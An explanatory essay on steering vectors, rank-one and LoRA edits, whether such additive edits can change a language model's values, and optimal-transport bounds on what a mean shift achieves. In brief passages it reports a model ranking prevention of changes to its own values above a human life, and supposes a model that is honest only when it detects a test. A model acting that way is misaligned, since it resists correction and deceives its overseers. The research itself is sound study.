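# Limits of additive edits for changing what a trained model values

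## Hidden states, steering vectors and rank-one edits

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to a language model's internal activations while the model generates text, in order to change how it behaves. A rank-one edit has the same purpose, but it changes one of the model's weight matrices by adding the simplest kind of nonzero matrix. Both are additive edits. They need little compute and data, and researchers have used steering vectors to make models less sycophantic, more truthful, or more or less ready to refuse a request. Some have hoped that such edits could also change what a model values. Whether they can is partly an experimental question and partly a geometric one. If we treat the model's activations as a cloud of points, an additive edit can move that cloud only in very restricted ways. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another,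 can be used to work out what those restrictions rule out.

### The residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers; GPT-3 had 96. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there:

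$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

The vector $h^{(\ell)}$ is the token's hidden state at layer $\ell$, also called its activation. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

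Steering works because the residual stream is a sum. A vector added at layer 13 reaches the later layers as one more term in that sum, just as the output of layer 12 does. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, though they also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do remove information. Attention also carries the added vector to later tokens, so a single addition in the middle of the network can affect everything downstream of it.

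A model computes one hidden state per token at each layer, and running the same prompt again gives the same numbers, so any variation comes from using different prompts. A thousand prompts, measured at the same layer and token position (say, the last token before the model's answer), give a thousand points in a space with thousands of dimensions. These points have a mean and a spread, which is usually wider in some directions than in others, and they may form separate clusters. If the prompts are a sample from a larger population, the points are a sample from a distribution of hidden states.

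Prompts that show a trait and prompts that don't produce two clouds of hidden states, and the distance between the clouds depends on the layer. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) plotted the clouds for refusing and not refusing in Llama 2 7B Chat. In two-dimensional plots, the clouds separated quite suddenly, at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

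### Making a steering vector

The most common way to make a steering vector is to take the difference between the means of two sets of hidden states. The method has changed little since Panickssery and colleagues applied it to seven behaviours in Llama 2.

Building a steering vector starts with contrasting examples. One method uses multiple-choice questions with two answers, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. One copy of the question ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (here, accepting the change), and a second copy ends with the other letter. Since the rest of the text is identical, subtracting one copy's hidden state from the other's cancels most of what they have in common. Free-text examples take more work. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, had the model write both members of each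 pair itself, once under an instruction to show the behaviour and once under an instruction to show its opposite.

The next step is to run the model on every example and record the hidden state at one layer and one position. For multiple-choice questions, the position is the answer letter. Free text has no obvious position to use, and Hundia and colleagues compared the average over the whole response, the last token of the response, and the last token before the response begins. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) treats the choice of source text and token positions as a variable separate from the rule that turns the recordings into a vector.

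That rule is usually the difference of means. For $N$ pairs, with $h_i^+$ recorded on the example that shows the trait and $h_i^-$ on the one that does not,

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right).$$

Suppose a model had hidden states of only three dimensions, and three pairs gave these recordings:

| Pair | With the trait | Without the trait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3, 4) | (1, 3, 4) | (2, 0, 0) |
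| 2 | (4, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 5, 2) | (1, 3, 2) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Mean | (3, 3, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, 1, 0) |

The steering vector is $v = (2, 1, 0)$, although no single pair differs by exactly that amount. The third coordinate varies a good deal from pair to pair but is the same within each pair, so its entry in $v$ is 0.

One alternative to the difference of means is the direction along which the differences vary most (their first principal component). Another is to train a classifier to separate the two sets of hidden states and use its weights. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared all three at the same layer of a seven-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The difference of means gave the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours they tested, sometimes by a wide margin. On the self-awareness questions it reached 80%,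 and no other method passed 36%.

Researchers must then choose the layer and the strength $\alpha$, the number that multiplies $v$, which they mostly do by trial. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7B model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B one. Hundia and colleagues calculated that searching 22 layers at 5 strengths takes 110 runs of the steered model for each behaviour. They also tested a shortcut. For each layer, they divided the gap between the two means along $v$ by the typical spread of the two clouds along $v$, which requires only the recordings already made. Trying just the three layers with the highest ratio took 15 runs and, on multiple-choice questions, recovered a median of 97% of the full search's improvement.

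Hidden states are much longer at some layers, and in some models, than in others, so a push that overwhelms one may be negligible for another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength of the push as a fraction of the current hidden state's length. The push is then not strictly constant, because its length varies from token to token even though its direction stays the same.

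Last comes the addition itself. While the model generates, the code replaces the hidden state at the chosen layer:

$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v.$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the trait. In the toy model with $\alpha = 2$, the hidden state $(0, 4, 1)$ becomes $(4, 6, 1)$ and $(5, -1, 3)$ becomes $(9, 1, 3)$. Any other hidden state would also move by $(4, 2, 0)$. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds it at layer 40 at every token, always picks the most likely next token to avoid randomness in the output, and includes a run with $\alpha = 0$ as a control.

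None of this requires training. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector, against ten minutes on two for fine-tuning the same model on a thousand examples. The weights stay as they were, so removing the edit is a matter of no longer adding the vector. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, count this reversibility among the main differences between steering and full fine-tuning. (Some researchers use "steering" more broadly. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) the word also covers changes that a small learned function computes from the hidden state. A steering vector in the narrow sense is the same whatever the input.)

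### Rank-one edits and LoRA

Inside each layer, weight matrices multiply vectors: a matrix $W$ takes in $h$ and gives out $Wh$. A rank-one edit replaces $W$ with

$$W + u a^{\top},$$

where $u$ is a column vector and $a^{\top}$ is a row vector. Their product is a matrix as large as $W$, but every one of its columns is a multiple of $u$. The edited layer therefore gives out $Wh + (a^{\top}h)\,u$.

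A steering vector adds the same vector to every hidden state. A rank-one edit also adds a vector along one fixed direction, $u$, but that vector's size and sign depend on the input through the scalar $a^{\top}h$.

In the toy model, let $u = (2, 1, 0)$ and $a = (0, 0.5, 0)$. The input $(0, 4, 1)$ gives $a^{\top}h = 2$, so its push is $(4, 2, 0)$, the same as the steering vector gave it. The input $(5, -1, 3)$ gives $-0.5$, so its push is $(-1, -0.5, 0)$, in the opposite direction. An input whose second coordinate is zero gets no push. This selectivity has made rank-one edits attractive for rewriting single facts, which can be done with a closed-form method.

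Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, finds edits of the same family by training. The rank of a matrix is the number of column-times-row products one needs to build it by addition. *LoRA* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that the weight changes a model needs for a new task have low rank. The method freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains only an added product,

$$W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$ is much smaller than either dimension of $W_0$. The pair $B$ and $A$ is the LoRA adapter and $r$ is its rank. With $r = 1$ the adapter is exactly a rank-one edit; with $r = 8$ it is a sum of eight. The saving is large. For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ columns and $d_{\text{out}}$ rows, the count of trainable numbers falls from $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ to $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$. If both dimensions are 4,096, that means from about 16.8 million to 65,536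 at rank 8, and to 8,192 at rank 1. A steering vector for the same layer has 4,096. Engineers can also fold the finished product $BA$ into the weights, as *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes, and the edited model then runs as fast as the original.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put all of these edits into one formula. A linear layer computes $Wh + b$, where $b$ is a constant vector called the bias, and an edited layer computes

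$$(W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b).$$

A steering vector changes only $b$, and a LoRA adapter in its usual form changes only $W$. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight changes in two models, of seven and nine billion parameters, and found curves of similar shape for all three methods. As strength grows from zero, the log-odds that the model prefers the target concept rise roughly linearly and then level off. The log-odds of a coherent answer that does the task peak near zero strength and fall on either side. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier noticed the same limit by inspecting the text, and kept their multipliers small because larger ones spoiled it.

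A weight edit can be turned into a steering vector, but the vector doesn't capture how the edit's effect varies between inputs. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) scale a LoRA adapter up very slightly from zero and measure how the hidden state at some layer begins to change. The change differs between inputs, so they average it over a dataset to get a single vector. This average is the best constant approximation in squared error, and the remaining error is the variation between inputs. The resulting vectors controlled behaviour more accurately than the existing steering methods they compared. How good the approximation can be depends on how close the adapter's effect was to a constant shift across inputs.

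### From value editing to activation addition

Researchers added vectors to the internal states of other networks before they tried it on language models. People working on image generators, for example, had found a direction that makes a face smile. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried the technique on a small network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. When they subtracted a "cheese vector", the network stopped heading for the cheese.

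Turner called the general idea algebraic value editing. Turner conjectured that one could "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining, with methods as simple as computing a "niceness vector" from a few prompts and adding it to later runs. Based on the maze evidence, Turner estimated a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for large language models.

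In 2023 the group moved on to GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1,600-dimensional hidden states. They took the difference between the hidden states for a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate", rather than averaging over a dataset. They multiplied this difference by five and added it just before layer 6. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unedited model continued with "you're a coward" and the edited one with "you're a wonderful person". Other vectors made the model bring up weddings or say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Some attempts failed, including an hour's search for a vector that would make the model speak French.

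One reader objected that it was pretentious to speak of editing a model's values when nobody knows what those values are, and Turner replied that he had dropped the name for that reason. The technique became activation addition, and the wider field activation engineering. The paper that followed, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), claims control over "high-level output properties (like topic and sentiment)", a weaker claim than editing values.

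Turner was openly unsure how much the technique could do, with guesses ranging from "superficial stylistic edits" to "easy activation/deactivation of the model's priorities". A test score can't easily distinguish between the two. Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, toward taking a smaller reward sooner, and the share of answers matching that preference on 50 test questions rose from 24% to 98%. The model might have come to put more weight on the near term, or the vector might have made the impatient answer likelier without changing how the model weighs now against later. The score therefore leaves open whether an edit this simple can change a value, in the sense of a disposition to give a consideration a certain weight when it conflicts with others, or only how often a behaviour appears.

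## What it means to change what a model values

To tell whether an edit has changed a value or only a behaviour, we need to know what a value is. Philosophers have studied dispositions, which include values, and psychologists have studied values in people. Much of this work also applies to language models.

### Dispositions

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, because it would break if struck. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. Each one links a stimulus condition (being struck) to a manifestation (breaking). The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

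For a language model, the condition is a kind of situation set up by the incoming text, and the manifestation is a kind of reply. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the condition makes the manifestation probable, not certain. A sycophantic model is one that would probably praise bad work, whoever wrote it and whatever kind of work it was. Models are easier to study than glasses in one respect, because a researcher can put the same model in a thousand situations without changing it.

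The simple analysis has well-known counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, but it is still fragile, and the packing only masks the disposition. David Lewis described the reverse case, in which a styrofoam dish mimics fragility. The dish isn't fragile, but someone within earshot who hates the sound of styrofoam will tear it apart as soon as anything strikes it. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time.

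These cases also arise in models. A filter that blocks a model's lies before the user sees them masks a disposition to lie. A model that tells the truth only because the truth happens to please the user mimics honesty. A model that becomes honest whenever it detects a test is like Martin's wire, because the test changes the disposition it was meant to measure.

Lewis's solution was to tie a disposition to some intrinsic property of the object that would help cause the manifestation. In a model, the obvious candidate is the weights. A steering vector doesn't change the weights, so on this view it looks like packing material, and removing it restores the old disposition. But a model deployed with the vector permanently on is a combined system with dispositions of its own. That system is the fair thing to assess, since anyone hoping to change values this way would leave the vector on. A rank-one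 edit doesn't raise this question because it is part of the weights.

### Values and Schwartz's circle

According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory of basic human values is widely used, values hold across situations, unlike norms and attitudes, which usually concern specific actions or objects. People rank their values by importance, and the trade-off among the values relevant to a situation guides how they act. Schwartz also ties values to feeling, but a definition for models can leave that out.

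A model's values, too, depend on how much weight it gives each consideration when considerations conflict. Suppose a shop uses a model to sell laptops and tells it to close sales, and a customer asks about a laptop with a worn battery. A model that mentions the battery once the fault would cost the customer \$50 gives honesty more weight against its instructions than one that mentions it only once the fault would cost \$500.

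Style, topic, stated opinions and roles can all be mistaken for values. Bluntness and warmth are matters of style. The vector that made GPT-2-XL bring up weddings changed its topic. A model can state the opinion that honesty matters more than sales and still keep quiet about the battery. A role depends on a request, so a model asked to play a ruthless tycoon will make ruthless choices until the user ends the game. Any of these may change along with a value (a model that cared more about honesty might well talk about it more), so a change in one of them is weak evidence about whether the value changed. The difference shows when honesty conflicts with another goal, such as making a sale.

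Schwartz identifies ten values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. One dimension of the circle contrasts openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) with conservation (security, conformity, tradition). The other contrasts self-enhancement (power, achievement) with self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Universalism is concern for all people and for nature, and benevolence is concern for those close to us. Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement.

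The circle describes how values are related in people, and a model's values may not be related in the same way. Still, it shows that we shouldn't expect a change in one value to leave all the others unchanged. Someone who comes to care more about power will usually care less about other people's welfare, because seeking power tends to harm it.

### Four tests of a faithful change

After a faithful change, the model acts, across situations, as a model with the intended value would act. This gives four tests:

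1. *Reach.* The change appears in situations unlike those that went into making the edit.
2. *Trade-offs.* The weights between considerations change by the right amounts.
3. *Side effects.* Unrelated conduct stays as it was.
4. *Persistence.* The change lasts through long conversations and under pressure.

If the examples behind an honesty edit all came from selling laptops, reach means that the model should also admit when code it has just written fails a test. The trade-off test needs a target. If the aim was to lower the laptop threshold from \$500 to \$50, a model that interrupts a sale to report a fifty-cent scratch has overshot. Judging side effects requires deciding which conduct is unrelated to the edit, and Schwartz's circle shows that this can't include every other value. The edit should leave arithmetic and recipes unchanged, but it should probably weaken the model's loyalty to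 an employer who wants it to lie. A test of persistence might have the customer say "just tell me it's fine" five times.

A model might mention honesty more often but lie as before. It might do well on every topic with a judge who looks for honest-sounding language, so it could also pass a careless test of reach. The trade-off test reveals the problem, because the battery threshold hasn't moved. An edit made from texts about honesty, rather than texts in which someone gives something up to be honest, could plausibly produce this result.

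A model that is honest only when honesty doesn't conflict with anything else it values is hard to detect. It admits that it doesn't know the population of a village, and it corrects its own spelling. A thousand tests like these, on a thousand subjects, would show that its honesty extends across many subjects, but not how much weight it gives to honesty, because nothing in them competes with honesty. Measuring that weight requires cases where the model has to choose between honesty and something else it values.

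An edit can also make a model blunt when nothing is at stake, so that it tells a user who asked for a packing list that their holiday plans are dull. If the model now also discloses the battery, the edit may have given honesty too much weight, but if it still hides the battery, the edit has changed only its manners. The rude remark is the same either way, so distinguishing the two requires a test in which honesty conflicts with another value.

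### Questionnaires, judges and Value Portrait

Psychologists mostly measure values by asking people about themselves. Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* introduces four questionnaires that do this, including a 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire that the European Social Survey uses. Researchers have given such questionnaires to language models. This is easy, but the questionnaires are probably in the training data, their items are abstract, and models' answers can change with the order of the options. Even when the answers are stable, they show only the opinions a model states.

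Researchers can instead let the model write freely and have a person or another model rate the values in the text. This is closer to ordinary use, and it allows long conversations. But a rater judges the values a text appears to express, and these may differ from the values of people who agree with it. To check this, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, had people rate how similar texts from two existing datasets were to their own thoughts, then compared the ratings with their scores on a values questionnaire. The comparison supported the dataset's value label for only 5% of the sampled items from one dataset and 10% from the other.

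Han and colleagues designed Value Portrait to be a better test. They took 104 real queries, some from conversations with chatbots and others from an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five varied responses to each, making 520 items. The researchers then recruited 681 people, about 46 for each item, who rated how similar the response was to their own thoughts and filled in the 21-item questionnaire. An item counts towards a value if people's ratings of it correlate with their questionnaire scores for that value at 0.3 or higher. A model being tested gives the same similarity ratings under six versions of the prompt. Its score for each value is its average rating on the items for that value minus its average over all items. The subtraction removes any general tendency to agree, so the scores measure relative priorities.

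Most of the 44 models Han and colleagues tested put Benevolence, Security and Self-Direction high and Power, Achievement and Tradition low. They also used a system prompt to tell GPT-4o that it held one of the ten values, and included a definition of that value. The table shows how its scores changed for two of the ten, with values that are next to each other on the circle in neighbouring rows.

| Value | Told to value Power | Told to value Benevolence |
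|---|---|---|
| Universalism | −1.10 | +0.24 |
| Benevolence | −0.86 | +0.11 |
| Conformity | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Tradition | −0.35 | +0.21 |
| Security | +0.47 | +1.08 |
| Power | +0.55 | −0.27 |
| Achievement | +0.49 | −0.26 |
| Hedonism | −0.18 | −0.04 |
| Stimulation | −0.19 | −0.36 |
| Self-Direction | −0.28 | +0.44 |

Prompting GPT-4o towards Power lowered Universalism by 1.10, twice as much as it raised Power, and the values neighbouring Power also rose. This roughly matches the circular structure of human values. Because the scores are relative, raising some tends to lower others, but this wouldn't explain why Universalism and Benevolence fell so much further than Hedonism. The Benevolence prompt worked less well and mostly raised Security. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence, but its Benevolence score was already high, so it may have had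 little room to rise.

"You value power" is a request to play a role, and a model with information about how power-hungry people think can fill in the rest of the profile without gaining a new value. The resulting profile can also be wrong. When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was left-wing or right-wing, its Hedonism scores differed by 0.74, while the gap between real left-wing and right-wing Europeans was 0.03. A score profile that fits the circle therefore shows that the model can represent a set of values consistently, but not that it has them. The similarity ratings are also self-reports, and the model does not have to give anything up to make them.

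*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values that models express in short answers with those they express in longer arguments, and found only a weak correlation. An edit that changes a model's multiple-choice answers may therefore have little effect on the values it expresses in longer writing.

### Whether models have values to change

Dilemmas come closest to the definition of a value, because they force a choice. They are also the basis of the best-known argument that models have values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had each model pick the one it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders. Then they looked for a set of utilities, numbers expressing how much a model prefers each outcome, that would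 predict the choices. In their version the utility of an outcome varies a little from one choice to the next, with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, one divides the gap between the averages by their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}.$$

The model should then pick outcome 1 with probability $\Phi(z)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, each with variance 1, the model should pick the better one 76% of the time.

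No such numbers would fit haphazard choices. The fit improved steadily with the size of the model, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from hidden states with a linear formula, and more accurately in larger models. They concluded that value systems had emerged in the models, some of them disturbing. They estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked outright. They also reported that rewriting a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizen assembly reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios.

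In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) question how much a good fit proves. They point out that utilities can often be fitted to a fixed set of choices, and that values should also predict new ones. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, by varying a single property. When models compared the versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. When models compared each version with an unrelated outcome, a better version should have won at least as often as a worse one, but this held across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases. Larger models did no better. Reasoning before answering did help the three sizes of GPT-5.4. The smallest scored 58.2% with reasoning, while the largest scored 41.3% without it.

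This measure is strange because a model fails if it shows a single small dip, but passes if it ignores the property and chooses the same way at every step. The overall trend was upward in most cases. The result counts against the idea that models have precise, stable utilities, but much less against the idea that they have rough priorities.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices with no context and while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet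 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

Some of this variation is compatible with having values. Schwartz says that a value influences action only when the context makes it relevant, and people write differently for a teacher and for Reddit. But a model might instead pick the answer that suits the essay, which is closer to playing a role. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish changed preferences from changed guesses about what the user expects. Either way, a trade-off measured in one context is poor evidence about the same trade-off in another.

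A third experiment tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict 94% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Blind judges preferred the work a model did for an outcome it ranked high over the work it did for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were told to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons. The models could therefore do better work, but their preferences had no detectable effect on its quality.

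The models produced worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so consequences weren't irrelevant to them. This counts against the objection that they gave their duty to the user enough weight to work equally well whatever their other preferences, as a good translator does the same job whichever charity gets the fee. The experiment shows that even a coherent ranking of outcomes may not influence conduct where one would expect it to, which is a failure of reach in the terms of the four tests.

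Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which look inside a model for beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretation should rest on behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) allows that models have desires in an undemanding sense that doesn't imply consciousness. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-desires" to the entity that persists through a conversation instead of to the model as such.

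A model can have a value, in the sense of a disposition to weigh considerations, without having feelings or a utility function in its hidden states. But this disposition includes what the model would do in situations nobody has tried. Behavioural evidence alone is therefore limited, because a model that has the value and one that only mimics it can behave the same way on every test so far. Internal evidence may help predict where their behaviour will differ.

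Chalmers's view makes persistence especially important, since a model may settle into different priorities in different conversations. If the weight a model gives each value varies with context as much as Trhlik and colleagues found, an edit needs a target for each context. A vector that gives honesty the right weight in news articles could leave it too low in sales chats or push it far too high in condolence letters.

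## When shifting a distribution is the best way to move it

For a given context, layer and token position, the current model produces one distribution of hidden states, and a model that had undergone a faithful change would produce another. Researchers don't have the second distribution in practice, so they use hidden states recorded on examples that show the trait as a stand-in. A natural aim for an edit is to move the first distribution onto the second. A steering vector can only shift the whole distribution without changing its shape. We can use optimal transport to determine when a shift is enough and how far it falls short when it isn't.

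### Transport maps and couplings

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) describes a worker with a shovel turning a heap of sand into a sand castle of the same volume. The same problem applies to probability distributions because they all have the same total mass, 1.

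A transport map from a distribution $\mu$ to a distribution $\nu$ is a rule $T$ that gives every point $x$ of $\mu$ a destination $T(x)$, so that the moved points form $\nu$. In symbols, for every region $B$,

$$\nu(B) = \mu(\{x : T(x) \in B\}).$$

The share of $\nu$ inside $B$ has to equal the share of $\mu$ that $T$ sends there.

Usually, many maps turn one distribution into another. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (Peyré, 2025) gives the example of a round Gaussian cloud. Rotating the cloud about its centre moves almost every point but leaves the distribution unchanged. Monge's problem is to find the map that moves the points least, measured here by the average squared distance they move.

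Squaring the distance can make a shift the only best way to move a distribution. Suppose a row of books fills a shelf from position 0 to position 2 and has to fill positions 1 to 3. We could slide every book 1 to the right, or lift the left half of the row over the right half, which moves those books by 2 and the others not at all. The average distance is 1 either way, but the average squared distance is 1 for sliding and 2 for lifting. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) uses this example to show that many maps can share the smallest average distance, while only the slide minimizes the average squared distance.

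A transport map must send all the mass at a point to a single destination. If all of $\mu$ sits at $+1$, while $\nu$ has half its mass at $-1$ and half at $+1$, no transport map from $\mu$ to $\nu$ exists. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed the mass at one point to go to several destinations. A coupling states how much mass goes from each point of $\mu$ to each point of $\nu$. For finitely many points, it is a table of non-negative numbers in which row $i$ adds up to the mass at the $i$th source point and column $j$ adds up to the mass at the $j$th target point. In the example above, the table has a single row, $(½, ½)$.

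Some coupling always exists, and for finite clouds, computers can find an optimal one efficiently by solving a linear program. Peyré and Cuturi note that 70 points on each side already allow more than $10^{100}$ one-to-one pairings, far too many to try individually. If both clouds have the same number of equally weighted points, at least one optimal coupling is a one-to-one pairing, so splitting a point's weight among several targets can't improve the result.

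The Wasserstein distance is the square root of the lowest cost:

$$W_2(\mu,\nu) = \sqrt{\min \; \mathbb{E}\,|X-Y|^2}.$$

Here $X$ is a random point of $\mu$, $Y$ is the point of $\nu$ that the coupling pairs with it, and the minimum is over all couplings. Between two single points, $W_2$ is the ordinary distance. Unlike some other measures of difference, it remains meaningful when the distributions don't overlap. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so if the distance to the target is still above zero after an edit, the edit hasn't reproduced the target distribution.

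### Brenier's theorem

Around 1990 the French mathematician Yann Brenier showed what the cheapest map looks like. The theorem needs two conditions. Both distributions must have a finite average squared length, and $\mu$ must have a density, which means that it spreads its mass through the space and puts none on single points, lines or surfaces. Then there is exactly one optimal transport map (apart from what it does on sets with no mass), and it has the form

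$$T(x) = \nabla\varphi(x)$$

for some convex function $\varphi$. A convex function is bowl-shaped, in the sense that a straight line between two points of its graph never dips below the graph, and $\nabla\varphi$ is its gradient, the vector of its slopes. The theorem also works in reverse: if the gradient of a convex function carries $\mu$ to $\nu$, it is the optimal map.

In one dimension, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the optimal map keeps points in order. The smallest source point goes to the smallest target point, the next smallest to the next, and so on. In more dimensions there is no single order to keep, but any two points $x$ and $x'$ still satisfy

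$$(T(x)-T(x'))\cdot(x-x') \ge 0,$$

so the map never reverses the direction from one point to another.

The squared distance expands as $|x-y|^2 = |x|^2 + |y|^2 - 2\,x\cdot y$, and the averages of the first two terms are the same for every coupling. The optimal coupling, which minimizes the average squared distance, therefore has the largest average $x\cdot y$. It sends points far out in some direction to targets far out in a similar direction. By the theory of linear programming, there is then a convex function $\varphi$ such that each $x$ goes to a slope of $\varphi$ at $x$. If $\varphi$ has a kink at some point, it has several slopes there, and the mass at that point might have to split. But kinks take up no volume, so a distribution with a density puts no mass on them.

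A constant shift $T(x) = x + v$ is the gradient of the convex function $\varphi(x) = \tfrac12|x|^2 + v\cdot x$, so it is always the optimal way, in mean squared distance, to reach the distribution it produces. *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (Hamm and Korzeniowski, 2023) points out that a rotation is not the gradient of a convex function, so it can't be the optimal map from a distribution to its rotated copy. Adding a steering vector is a constant shift, so it moves activations no further than necessary to reach the resulting distribution, but that distribution may still be the wrong one.

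Strictly speaking, hidden states have no density, because they are computed from texts, and all possible texts could in principle be listed. Treating hidden states as if they had a density is an idealisation, but the result that matters most for steering doesn't depend on it.

### Means and shapes

Let $m_\mu$ and $m_\nu$ be the means of the two distributions. For any coupling, we can split the gap between two paired points into the gap between the means and a remainder:

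$$X - Y = (m_\mu - m_\nu) + \big[(X-m_\mu)-(Y-m_\nu)\big].$$

Squaring this and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}|X-Y|^2 = |m_\mu-m_\nu|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big|(X-m_\mu)-(Y-m_\nu)\big|^2 + 2\,(m_\mu-m_\nu)\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[(X-m_\mu)-(Y-m_\nu)\big].$$

The last term is zero, since $X-m_\mu$ and $Y-m_\nu$ both average to zero however the coupling pairs them. The first term doesn't depend on the coupling either. Choosing the cheapest coupling therefore affects only the middle term, and

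$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu) = |m_\mu-m_\nu|^2 + W_2^2(\tilde\mu,\tilde\nu),$$

where $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\nu$ are the same distributions after centring, that is, after subtracting their means. The squared distance is the squared difference of means plus a difference in shape. Shape here covers everything except the position of the mean, such as how widely the cloud spreads, which way it leans, how many clusters it has and how heavy its tails are.

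Now add a vector $v$ to every point of $\mu$. The mean moves by $v$ and the centred distribution stays the same, so the squared distance to the target becomes

$$|m_\mu + v - m_\nu|^2 + W_2^2(\tilde\mu,\tilde\nu).$$

The best constant shift is $v = m_\nu - m_\mu$, the difference of means. It reduces the first term to zero and leaves the second, the difference in shape, which does not depend on $v$.

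Im and Li had found by experiment that the difference of means steers better than two other ways of making a vector. The identity gives a separate reason to prefer it, although bringing two clouds close together does not guarantee good scores on multiple-choice questions. Adding the difference of means with strength $\alpha$ leaves $(1-\alpha)^2|m_\mu-m_\nu|^2$ plus the shape term, so $\alpha = 1$ brings the clouds closest, and $\alpha = 2$ leaves them as far apart as they were with no edit.

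We can check this with the three-dimensional toy model from earlier. Its three pairs differed by (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), which gave the steering vector (2, 1, 0). The optimal coupling matches each point with the other member of its pair, so the squared distances are 4, 10 and 5, with an average of 6.33. After the shift they are 1, 1 and 2, with an average of 1.33. The shift therefore reduces the average by 5, the squared length of the steering vector, and the remaining 1.33 is the difference in shape.

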